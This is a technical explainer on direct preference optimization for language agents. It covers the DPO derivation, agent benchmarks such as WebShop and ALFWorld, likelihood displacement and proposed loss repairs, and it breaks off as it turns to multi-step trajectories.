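# Direct preference optimization for agents, multimodal models and embodied planning

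## Learning from comparisons, and what makes a model an agent

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each training example has one input and two outputs, one of which is labeled as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, because it needs no separate model to score the outputs. They tested it on single pieces of text, such as summaries and dialogue replies. Researchers have since applied it to models that shop on websites, read or generate images, control robots and plan household chores. Some of these models are agents, which act in an environment and see the result of each action before choosing the next. An agent may act many times before anyone can tell whether it did well, so two of its attempts are harder to learn from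 than two answers to a question.

### One task, two attempts

Take the instruction to put a chilled apple on the dinner table. Wang, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *World Modeling Makes a Better Planner*, use tasks of this kind in a simulated home. A program checks the final state, and the attempt succeeds only if the apple is cold and on the table. The model chooses one action at a time from a short list (find, pick up, put down, open, close and a few more), and the simulator carries the action out if its preconditions hold. To put something down, for instance, the agent must be holding it. Here are two attempts, the first adapted from a twelve-step plan that the same paper prints for a chilled tomato:

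- *Attempt A:* find apple, pick up apple, find fridge, open fridge, put down apple, close fridge, open fridge, find apple, pick up apple, close fridge, find table, put down apple.
- *Attempt B:* find apple, find fridge, open fridge, put down apple (fails), close fridge, find table, put down apple (fails).

Most of attempt B is sensible, but it leaves out one action near the start, so neither placement can work. Wang and colleagues show a real model making this kind of mistake. Their fine-tuned model, asked to put a washed plate in the fridge, tries to put down a plate it never picked up and does not recover.

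The *policy* is the model treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the instruction and everything that has happened so far. An *observation* is what the environment returns after an action, here a success or failure message and a new camera view. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, with its observations and actions in order. With their observations filled in, attempts A and B are two trajectories for the same instruction. They form a *preference pair* in which A is preferred and B is rejected.

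Song, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Trial and Error*, write the probability of a trajectory $e$ under an instruction $u$ as a product over its actions:

$$\pi_\theta(e \mid u) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(a_j \mid u, a_1, o_1, \ldots, o_{j-1})$$

Here $a_j$ is the $j$-th action, $o_j$ is the observation that follows it, and $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable parameters. The observations appear only as conditions because the environment, not the model, produces them. Training affects later observations only by changing the model's actions.

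Each factor depends on the whole history because the latest observation is rarely enough. Once the fridge door closes in attempt A, the apple is out of sight, and only the record of earlier steps shows where it went. This is *partial observability*, which means the agent sees only part of the environment's full state. Often the agent does not know at the start where the object is. In one apple task reprinted in *3SPO*, a 2026 paper on training agents, the opening text lists nine cabinets, thirteen drawers and a fridge, but no apple, and the agent begins its search at cabinet 1.

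### Copying an expert

Training an agent usually starts with collecting successful attempts from an expert, which may be a person, a hand-written program or a stronger model, and training the model to reproduce them. This is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), also called behavioural cloning when the examples are expert actions. Training a student to imitate a strong teacher's actions is still the dominant pattern for language agents, according to *Training the Orchestrator* (2026).

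Song and colleagues join the instruction, actions and observations into one long text. The training loss is the sum of $-\log \pi_\theta(t_k \mid t_{<k})$ over the tokens $t_k$ (words or pieces of words) that belong to actions. The observations are part of the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

The expert's record covers only the situations the expert encountered. In Attempt A, the agent never stands at an open fridge with empty hands after failing to put down an apple. A model that gets there by mistake has no example to follow, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the expert's path. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes this same drift, which is called *compounding errors*.

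Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify how bad this can get in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. A policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states the expert visits can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in expectation over a task of $T$ steps, rather than the $T\epsilon$ one might hope for. The bound is quadratic because the first mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and may cause mistakes at every step that remains. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the worst case is an expected 0.25 mistakes over 5 steps, one over 10 and about two over 14.

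Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert what it would have done in each state the learner reached, adds those answers to the training data and retrains the learner. In *ALFWorld*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) compared DAgger with copying recorded demonstrations, using a small text agent in simulated households. When the agent always chose its most probable words, the DAgger version solved 19 per cent of held-out tasks in familiar rooms and 22 per cent in new ones, compared with 10 and 9 per cent for the version trained only to copy. DAgger's higher scores fit the theory, but they come from selected training runs of an agent far weaker than today's, so the size of the gap may not carry over to current agents.

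The growth need not be quadratic, however. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) reanalysed cloning with the logarithmic loss, which language models use. They proved that if the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the student uses one set of parameters at every step, the loss in performance need grow only linearly with the length of the task. It need not grow at all if the total reward has a fixed range, as when an attempt earns a single score between 0 and 1.

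Their main results assume that the student can represent the expert's policy, but a small model imitating a much larger one may well be unable to. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) still identifies the problem to solve as a weaker student reaching states absent from the expert data. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) addresses this problem with a method close to DAgger. A teacher finds the first wrong step in the student's own attempt and corrects it there, which reduces the worst-case growth in error from quadratic back to linear.

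Cloning also has to discard attempt B, because it can only imitate. A failed attempt is easy to collect and shows exactly which error the current model makes, but using it requires a way to learn that one output is worse than another.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard method for learning from such comparisons came from work on chat models and has three stages. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) applied it to GPT-3, and human judges preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model.

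The process begins with supervised fine-tuning, as above. A frozen copy of the resulting model then serves as the *reference policy*.

Next comes the reward model. The fine-tuned model produces two outputs for the same input, and a person marks the better one. A separate network, usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a last layer that outputs a single number, learns to give the preferred output a higher score. To turn scores into predictions about choices, developers commonly assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the probability that output $y_1$ beats output $y_2$ for input $x$ is

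$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give an even chance, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent and a lead of 3 about 95 per cent. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both rewards changes nothing. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the collected pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred output and $y_l$ the rejected one.

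In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn high scores from this reward model. Rafailov and colleagues state the goal as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. If the policy makes an output ten times as likely as the reference policy does, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the output's reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point.

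The penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model is needed because the reward model learned from that model's outputs and is reliable only for similar text. Without the penalty, the policy can drift toward outputs that score well by accident, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

The usual algorithm for this stage is PPO (proximal policy optimization). It samples outputs from the current policy, scores them, and raises the probability of those that scored above a learned value estimate, while keeping each update small. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) replaces the value estimate with the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. It is still used for agents, as in *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026), which adds a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised model.

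Both algorithms are *online*, meaning they learn from new attempts the model makes during training, whereas basic DPO is *offline* and learns from pairs collected beforehand.

Training an agent often doesn't require a person to mark the better output, because the environment can score each attempt. Song and colleagues pair an expert's attempt at a task with the model's own, prefer the one with the higher final reward, and discard ties. How much the model can learn from a pair therefore depends on how finely the environment scores attempts.

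### Three text environments

Much of the work on DPO for text agents uses the same three simulators. Song and colleagues report these figures for their training data:

| Environment | Training tasks | Average turns per expert attempt | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1,938 | 4.9 | graded, 0 to 1 |
| ScienceWorld | 1,483 | 14.4 | graded, 0 to 1 |
| ALFWorld | 3,321 | 10.1 | success or failure |

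*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products from Amazon. The agent receives one of 12,087 written requests, types searches, clicks on results and options, and ends the attempt by buying something. The reward is the share of requirements that the purchase meets, counting attributes, options such as size or colour, and the price limit. A multiplier lowers the reward when the product is of the wrong type, because different types of product can meet the same requirements. Butter and plant-based meat, for example, may both be free of genetically modified ingredients and come in packs of two.

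In one example from Song and colleagues, an agent must buy a hair growth treatment in the colour "3pc" for under 40 dollars. An agent that bought a suitable product without selecting that option scored 0.5, and one that selected it scored 1.0. Papers report both the average reward and the success rate, which counts only perfect scores, and the two can differ widely. Expert human shoppers had an average reward of 82.1 out of 100 but a success rate of only 59.6 per cent.

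*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a text simulation of primary-school science with ten connected locations and 30 tasks, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity by wiring it into a circuit with a light bulb. Each task has required subgoals and between 2 and 15 optional ones, and the score rises towards 1 as the agent meets them.

In the original version, a closed cupboard hides its contents. Song and colleagues tell their agents that all containers are already open and that the agents can teleport to any room, which removes much of the searching. The environment's uncertainty is about where the relevant objects are, and *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) finds that their possible locations vary far less than in ALFWorld.

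*ALFWorld*, the household simulator in the DAgger comparison above, turns scenes from ALFRED, an earlier visual benchmark, into text. It has six types of task, including heating, cooling or cleaning an object and putting it somewhere, and it tests agents in rooms they trained in and in new ones. Its actions are coarser than those in attempts A and B. Cooling an apple with the fridge is a single command, so an agent that has found the apple only needs to take it, go to the fridge, cool it, go to the table and put it down.

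When a command fails, the only reply is "Nothing happens". Some of those failures had little to do with planning. *StateAct* (2024) notes that releases before December 2024 accepted "put apple 1 in/on table 1" but rejected "put apple 1 on table 1".

ALFWorld gives a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, so the reward alone is not enough to rank two failed attempts. An agent that chilled the apple but left it on the wrong counter gets the same 0 as one that never found the apple. WebShop gives partial scores, so a purchase that scores 0.5 ranks above one that scores 0.3, although both fell short.

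## How DPO trains a model without a separate reward model

DPO replaces the last two stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback with a single loss, computed from the policy's probabilities for the two outputs in each preference pair. Rafailov and colleagues derived this loss by solving the reinforcement learning problem analytically for an arbitrary reward, then rearranging the solution to express the reward in terms of the policy.

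### The derivation

Start from the goal in the previous section, which is to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's outputs, so for a single input $x$ everything fits under one expectation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

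Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can then move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}} \right]$$

The denominator is the reference policy's probability for an output, multiplied by a factor that grows with the output's reward. If these products added up to one, they would form a probability distribution and the whole expression would be a KL divergence. In general they don't, so divide them by their sum, the *partition function*:

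$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \qquad\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With this definition of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The $\log Z(x)$ term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. If two outputs start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy makes the higher-reward one $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely. At $\beta = 1$ the factor is only about 1.1.

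This solution predates DPO, but it was of little practical use, because the sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every text the model could produce. Rafailov and colleagues took the logarithm of both sides and solved for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The partition function is still there. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two outputs for the same input, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the chance that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, written entirely in probabilities that a language model can supply. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and maximising the likelihood of the recorded choices, gives the DPO loss:

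$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[ \log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right) \right]$$

Each of the two terms inside the logistic function is an *implicit reward*, written $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ below. The DPO loss is the same loss that trains an ordinary reward model, with implicit rewards replacing that model's scores.

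This example uses one preference pair and $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues. Before training, the policy is identical to the reference policy and assigns a log-probability of −20 to the preferred answer and −18 to the rejected one. Both implicit rewards are zero, so the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose training changes the log-probabilities to −19 and −21. The implicit rewards are then $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ and $0.1 \times (-3) = -0.3$, their margin is 0.4, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.4) = 0.513$.

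### What each update does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[ \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \big) \Big]$$

The bracket on the right pushes the preferred answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1, and it is largest for pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order. Every pair starts at 0.5. In the example the weight drops to 0.40 once the margin reaches 0.4. It would be 0.88 if the rejected answer led by 2, and 0.05 if the preferred answer led by 3. (An appendix of the 2023 paper prints the weight with the two rewards swapped, which would concentrate training on pairs already in the right order. The main text has it right.)

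"Wrong order" here refers to the change since the start of training. In the example, the reference policy makes the rejected answer about seven times as likely as the preferred one, but the pair starts with the same weight as one that the reference policy already orders correctly.

Without DPO's weight on each training pair, training can ruin the model's output. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without it, *unlikelihood training*, which raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. On summaries of forum posts, it produced text like "girl when when when when". A log-probability has no lower limit, so unlikelihood training can keep lowering the rejected answer's indefinitely, whereas DPO's weight shrinks as the margin between the two answers grows.

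### What "no separate reward model" means

DPO doesn't train a separate network to score answers, and the policy generates no text during training. DPO needs the reference policy's probabilities, but these never change. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert recommends computing them once and storing them, which cuts peak memory use by about half.

Training still produces a reward, which has the form $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. In their 2023 paper, Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a term $f(x)$ that depends on the input. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices, because the extra term cancels within a pair. They also lead to the same optimal policy, because the term adds the same amount to every answer's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every output some probability, each class of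 equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives a reward of this form. The subtracted term depends only on $x$, so the result stays in the class, and by the formula for $r$ above, it equals $\beta \log (\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

So writing the reward in terms of the policy loses no information that preference comparisons could have provided. It also means implicit rewards can be compared only between answers to the same input. For example, they can rank two plans for chilling an apple, but the theorem does not justify comparing either plan's score with that of a plan for washing a plate.

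A person or a model must also judge the pairs, and the judge is sometimes a reward model, used before DPO training instead of during it. According to Lambert, most current DPO training uses preferences from a strong language model, and NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 (December 2025) by combining DPO with a related method on data that a generative reward model had scored.

### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three writing tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The cleanest test used film reviews, because a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. GPT-2-large had to continue the opening words of each review so that the review was positive. The model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the researchers used the classifier's scores to pick the preferred continuation in each of the six possible pairs. Across 22 training runs with different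 methods and settings, they plotted average reward against KL divergence from the reference policy. DPO earned the most reward at every level of divergence, even against a version of PPO that used the classifier's true scores. Both methods optimise the same objective, so the gap shows that PPO fell short of the optimum, at least as the researchers had tuned it.

The experiment on summarizing Reddit posts started from a fine-tuned GPT-J and used human preferences that an earlier project had collected. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO's summaries won about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's won 57 per cent, each at its best sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random the choice of each token is). At high temperatures, PPO's results fell to the level of the base model, while DPO's fell less. When people compared the two directly, they chose DPO's summaries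 58 per cent of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges on 67 per cent of those comparisons, about as often as the judges agreed with each other (65 per cent). On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of comparisons against the reference summaries and PPO won 26 per cent.

The dialogue test used Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. DPO was the only method needing little compute whose replies beat the preferred replies in the test data, and it did about as well as sampling 128 replies and keeping the one that a learned reward model scored highest. The test had no working PPO model for comparison, because the researchers found no prompt or temperature at which a publicly available one beat the base model.

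These results made DPO popular, but they come from small models, and two of the three were judged mainly by GPT-4. Lambert recalls that people did not find data and settings that made DPO work well until the autumn of 2023. He lists several recent open models that still use it, including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 from 2025. He thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

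### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

If training in the worked example instead lowered the preferred answer's log-probability from −20 to −22 and the rejected answer's from −18 to −26, the implicit rewards would be −0.2 and −0.8. The margin would be 0.6 and the loss 0.437, which is lower than the 0.513 of the earlier outcome, even though the preferred answer would be only about a seventh as likely as it was before training.

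The DPO loss can decrease even when both answers become less likely, because it depends only on the gap between their implicit rewards. Most datasets have one pair per input, so the loss doesn't fix the combined probability of the two answers. When both probabilities fall, the lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a decrease in both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers.

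The effect may be harmless if the probability goes to equally good answers. To see where it goes, Razin and colleagues trained three models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each training run used a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and a single pair of one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that gained included "No" and "Never". But when the same model was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", most of the lost probability went harmlessly to other spellings of "yes".

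Their explanation is based on how a language model scores the next word. Each word's score is the dot product of its vector and a vector for the context. A DPO step moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. In an invented example with one coordinate for negation and one for plainness, "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, 0) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is (−1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +3. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but raises "Yes" relative to both, because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning and subtracting their vectors cancels what they share.

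For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). The score is $\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$, where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the context vectors at every position of the preferred and rejected answers. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. They sorted UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference pairs, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the group's score, the further the probability of its preferred answers fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Earlier work had suggested that a small number of edits between the two answers was a warning sign, but the number of edits did not predict these changes. So even if attempts A and B share most of their actions, that doesn't by itself show that training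 on them would make A less likely.

Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe request in a set, and marked refusals as preferred over answers that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the better one. Both answers were refusals for more than 70 per cent of the requests. After DPO, the share of training requests that the model refused fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, although no pair ranked a compliant answer above a refusal. The refusal rate of a smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent. Refusal rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts. Refusals also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of two refusals, so the pairs in which both answers complied were not the only cause.

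*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the drop also appears on new prompts in ordinary chat data, and attributes it partly to how developers build such datasets. UltraFeedback, for instance, collects answers to the same prompt from several models, and many of those answers mean much the same thing. DPO still improves chat models, and Im, Danieli and colleagues offer a reason in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026). In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, they found that most tokens' log-probabilities had moved by less than 2.5 in either direction, while the token that fell most in an answer had typically dropped by about 10. If 99 tokens each gain 0.05 and one loses 10, the answer's total log-probability falls by about 5, even though the model has become more likely to choose the right token in 99 of 100 positions.

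Some of the fall may also be a proper correction. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a gradient step raises an answer's probability when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the current implicit rewards predict. An answer that wins 60 per cent of the time should lose probability if the implicit rewards predict 70 per cent.

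### A lower loss with the pair still in the wrong order

The loss can also fall while the rejected answer remains more likely than the preferred one. If the example ends with log-probabilities of −19.5 for the preferred answer and −18.5 for the rejected one, the loss has dropped to 0.644, but the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, trace this to the reference policy. In the derivation, the optimal policy's log-probability difference between the two answers equals the reference policy's difference plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. Here the reference policy gives the rejected answer a log-probability 2 higher, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the preferred answer's true reward must be more than 0.2 higher for the optimal policy to make that answer more likely.

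Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback are equivalent only if every pair in the data meets this condition. That seems too strong, because the derivation never uses the order in which $\pi^*$ ranks the two answers. If their rewards differ by 0.1, people choose the better one only 52.5 per cent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, and over many such choices the DPO loss is lowest at a margin of exactly 0.1. The optimal policy for the reward has the same margin, even if it ranks the two answers in the wrong order. The two methods do differ when every label for a pair favours the same answer, which Yang and colleagues appear to assume in their proof and which is always the case if each pair gets only one label. A larger margin then always lowers the loss, so no finite margin minimises it.

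One practical concern is that the gradient may fade before the model learns to rank the preferred answer above the rejected one. This risk depends on how strongly the reference policy favours the rejected answer. If it favours that answer by 2, the weight on the pair is still 0.45 when the model being trained rates the two answers equally. If it favours it by 50, which is possible for long answers, the weight has fallen to 0.007 by that point. Yang and colleagues add to the loss an extra margin that the preferred answer must overcome. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test built from real user queries, from 28.9 to 32.6 per cent, with uncertainty of about 2 points on each figure.

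### When the model cannot represent the optimum

The derivation assumes the policy can be any probability distribution. But a neural network has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of input and answer, so raising one answer's probability inevitably changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that minimising the loss then selects, from the implicit rewards the network can express, the one whose predicted choices come closest to people's true choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. DPO finds the true reward if the network can express it. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the developers collected.

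They show how badly this can go with a model that has one parameter $\theta$ and three possible answers, whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so the second answer is best. At $\theta = 0$ all three are equally likely and the average reward is 2. Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third, and people prefer the first. The model can fit this preference only by increasing $\theta$, which makes the best answer less likely. At $\theta = 0.5$ the probabilities are about 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31, and the average reward has fallen to 1.88. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would have decreased $\theta$, as would DPO if most of the comparisons had been between the first two answers.

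More clean data or more careful optimisation cannot prevent this failure. But the proof assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy near its starting point, and uses a one-parameter model, which is an extreme case. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that the two-stage method does worse than DPO when the reward model is too limited to represent the true reward but the policy can represent the optimum. With networks of equal size, however, the paper argues that DPO is likely to be more affected by limited model capacity, because a policy has to spread the reward over individual tokens, which is a harder function to fit than a score for the whole answer.

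Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It gives each answer in the training data its own adjustable number, which is added to the implicit reward in the loss. A penalty restricts these numbers to differences in reward that would leave the reinforcement learning solution unchanged. The numbers can therefore account for what the network cannot express, without moving the policy away from that solution. After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39.3 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, compared with 27.1 per cent after plain DPO and 25.4 per cent before either kind of training. When the training pairs came from the exam's own questions, the scores were 52.0 per cent for AuxDPO and 46.6 per cent for DPO. These tests did not include the two-stage method, so they show that AuxDPO improves on DPO but not that it reaches the solution it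 was designed to recover.

### Repairs to the loss

The most direct way to counter likelihood displacement is to add a supervised term, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, which rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely. DPO-Positive, a 2024 variant, also adds a term that raises the preferred answer's probability. Its designers were targeting pairs that differ by only a few words, such as two solutions to the same arithmetic problem.

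Im and colleagues compared both with plain DPO and with their own method, N-DPO, which holds the combined probability of the two answers close to its original value. Its penalty is

$$\lambda \left( \log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)^2$$

where the bar means that each probability is adjusted for the length of the answer and $\lambda$ sets the strength. They trained three models on UltraFeedback. The table gives each model's win rate in per cent against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges chat answers, corrected for length. In brackets is the change in the average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

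| Training | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 18.8 | 4.5 |
| DPO | 23.7 (−2.8) | 21.7 (−3.3) | 9.0 (−1.6) |
| DPO with supervised term | 20.1 (+3.9) | 4.1 (+0.5) | 2.7 (−4.9) |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2 (+0.8) | 15.9 (+1.4) | 4.4 (+1.3) |
| N-DPO | 25.5 (−1.0) | 25.0 (+3.0) | 9.9 (+0.7) |

Keeping the preferred answer likely evidently doesn't ensure that a model gets better at conversation. DPO-Positive left all three models at or below their starting win rates, and the supervised term made Llama much worse. One plausible reason is that the preferred answers in UltraFeedback come from other models. The better of two answers can still be worse than what Llama would have written itself, and learning to copy it would then do harm.

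The same repairs did better on other tests. In the MMLU-Pro comparison by Gopalan and colleagues, DPO-Positive reached 32.6 per cent after training on UltraFeedback, compared with 27.1 for DPO. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that a supervised term stopped the fall in refusals. The preferred answers in that experiment were the model's own, so copying them was safe.

IPO (identity preference optimization) deals with a different weakness, the absence of a stopping point when all the labels for a pair agree. An explicit reward model tends to keep its scores moderate even then, and *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that dropping it removes this restraint, so the policy can drift towards giving one answer all the probability. IPO therefore changes the reward. As *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) sets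 it out, an answer's reward becomes the probability that people would prefer it to a fresh sample from the reference policy, which can never exceed 1. The resulting loss has a fixed target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \left( \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau} \right)^2 \right]$$

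Here $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, and the loss rises equally on either side of it. This solves the stopping problem but not displacement, as the two endings of the worked example show. In the good ending, where the preferred answer rose to −19, the difference between the log-ratios is 4. In the bad ending, where it fell to −22, the difference is 6. Both are 1 away from the target, so both have an IPO loss of 1. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) had already pointed out that IPO limits the gap between two answers but not how far either one moves. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement under IPO.

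IPO can also leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that the IPO loss can reach zero while the rejected answer is still more likely than the preferred one, if the reference policy favoured the rejected answer by more than $1/(2\tau)$. Test results comparing IPO with DPO are mixed. Gopalan and colleagues found that IPO scored 31.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, against 27.1 for DPO, but Yang and colleagues measured a length-corrected win rate of 20.4 per cent for IPO on AlpacaEval 2, against 25.1 for DPO.

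More recent proposals depart further from the original loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) examines which measures of distance could replace the KL divergence in the original objective, still allow a derivation like the one above, and keep the preferred answer's probability from collapsing.

Changing the data may be simpler. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling, and by more than with the supervised term. Keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85 per cent of the data is practical when a model can write new answers in seconds, but much less so when each example is a long attempt at a task. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) tries to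 avoid discarding data by keeping the similar pairs and treating each as noisy evidence of which direction improves the model, without training directly on the margin between its two answers.

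## From single answers to sequences of actions

The derivation of DPO treats an answer as a single choice: the policy picks one output from everything it could write, and a reward follows. An agent's attempt is different, because the agent and the environment produce it in turns. The obvious adaptation is to treat the whole attempt as one output anyway and put its probability into the DPO loss. The environment's share of that probability is the same under the trained policy and the reference policy, so it cancels in the ratio. Only the agent's own actions remain:

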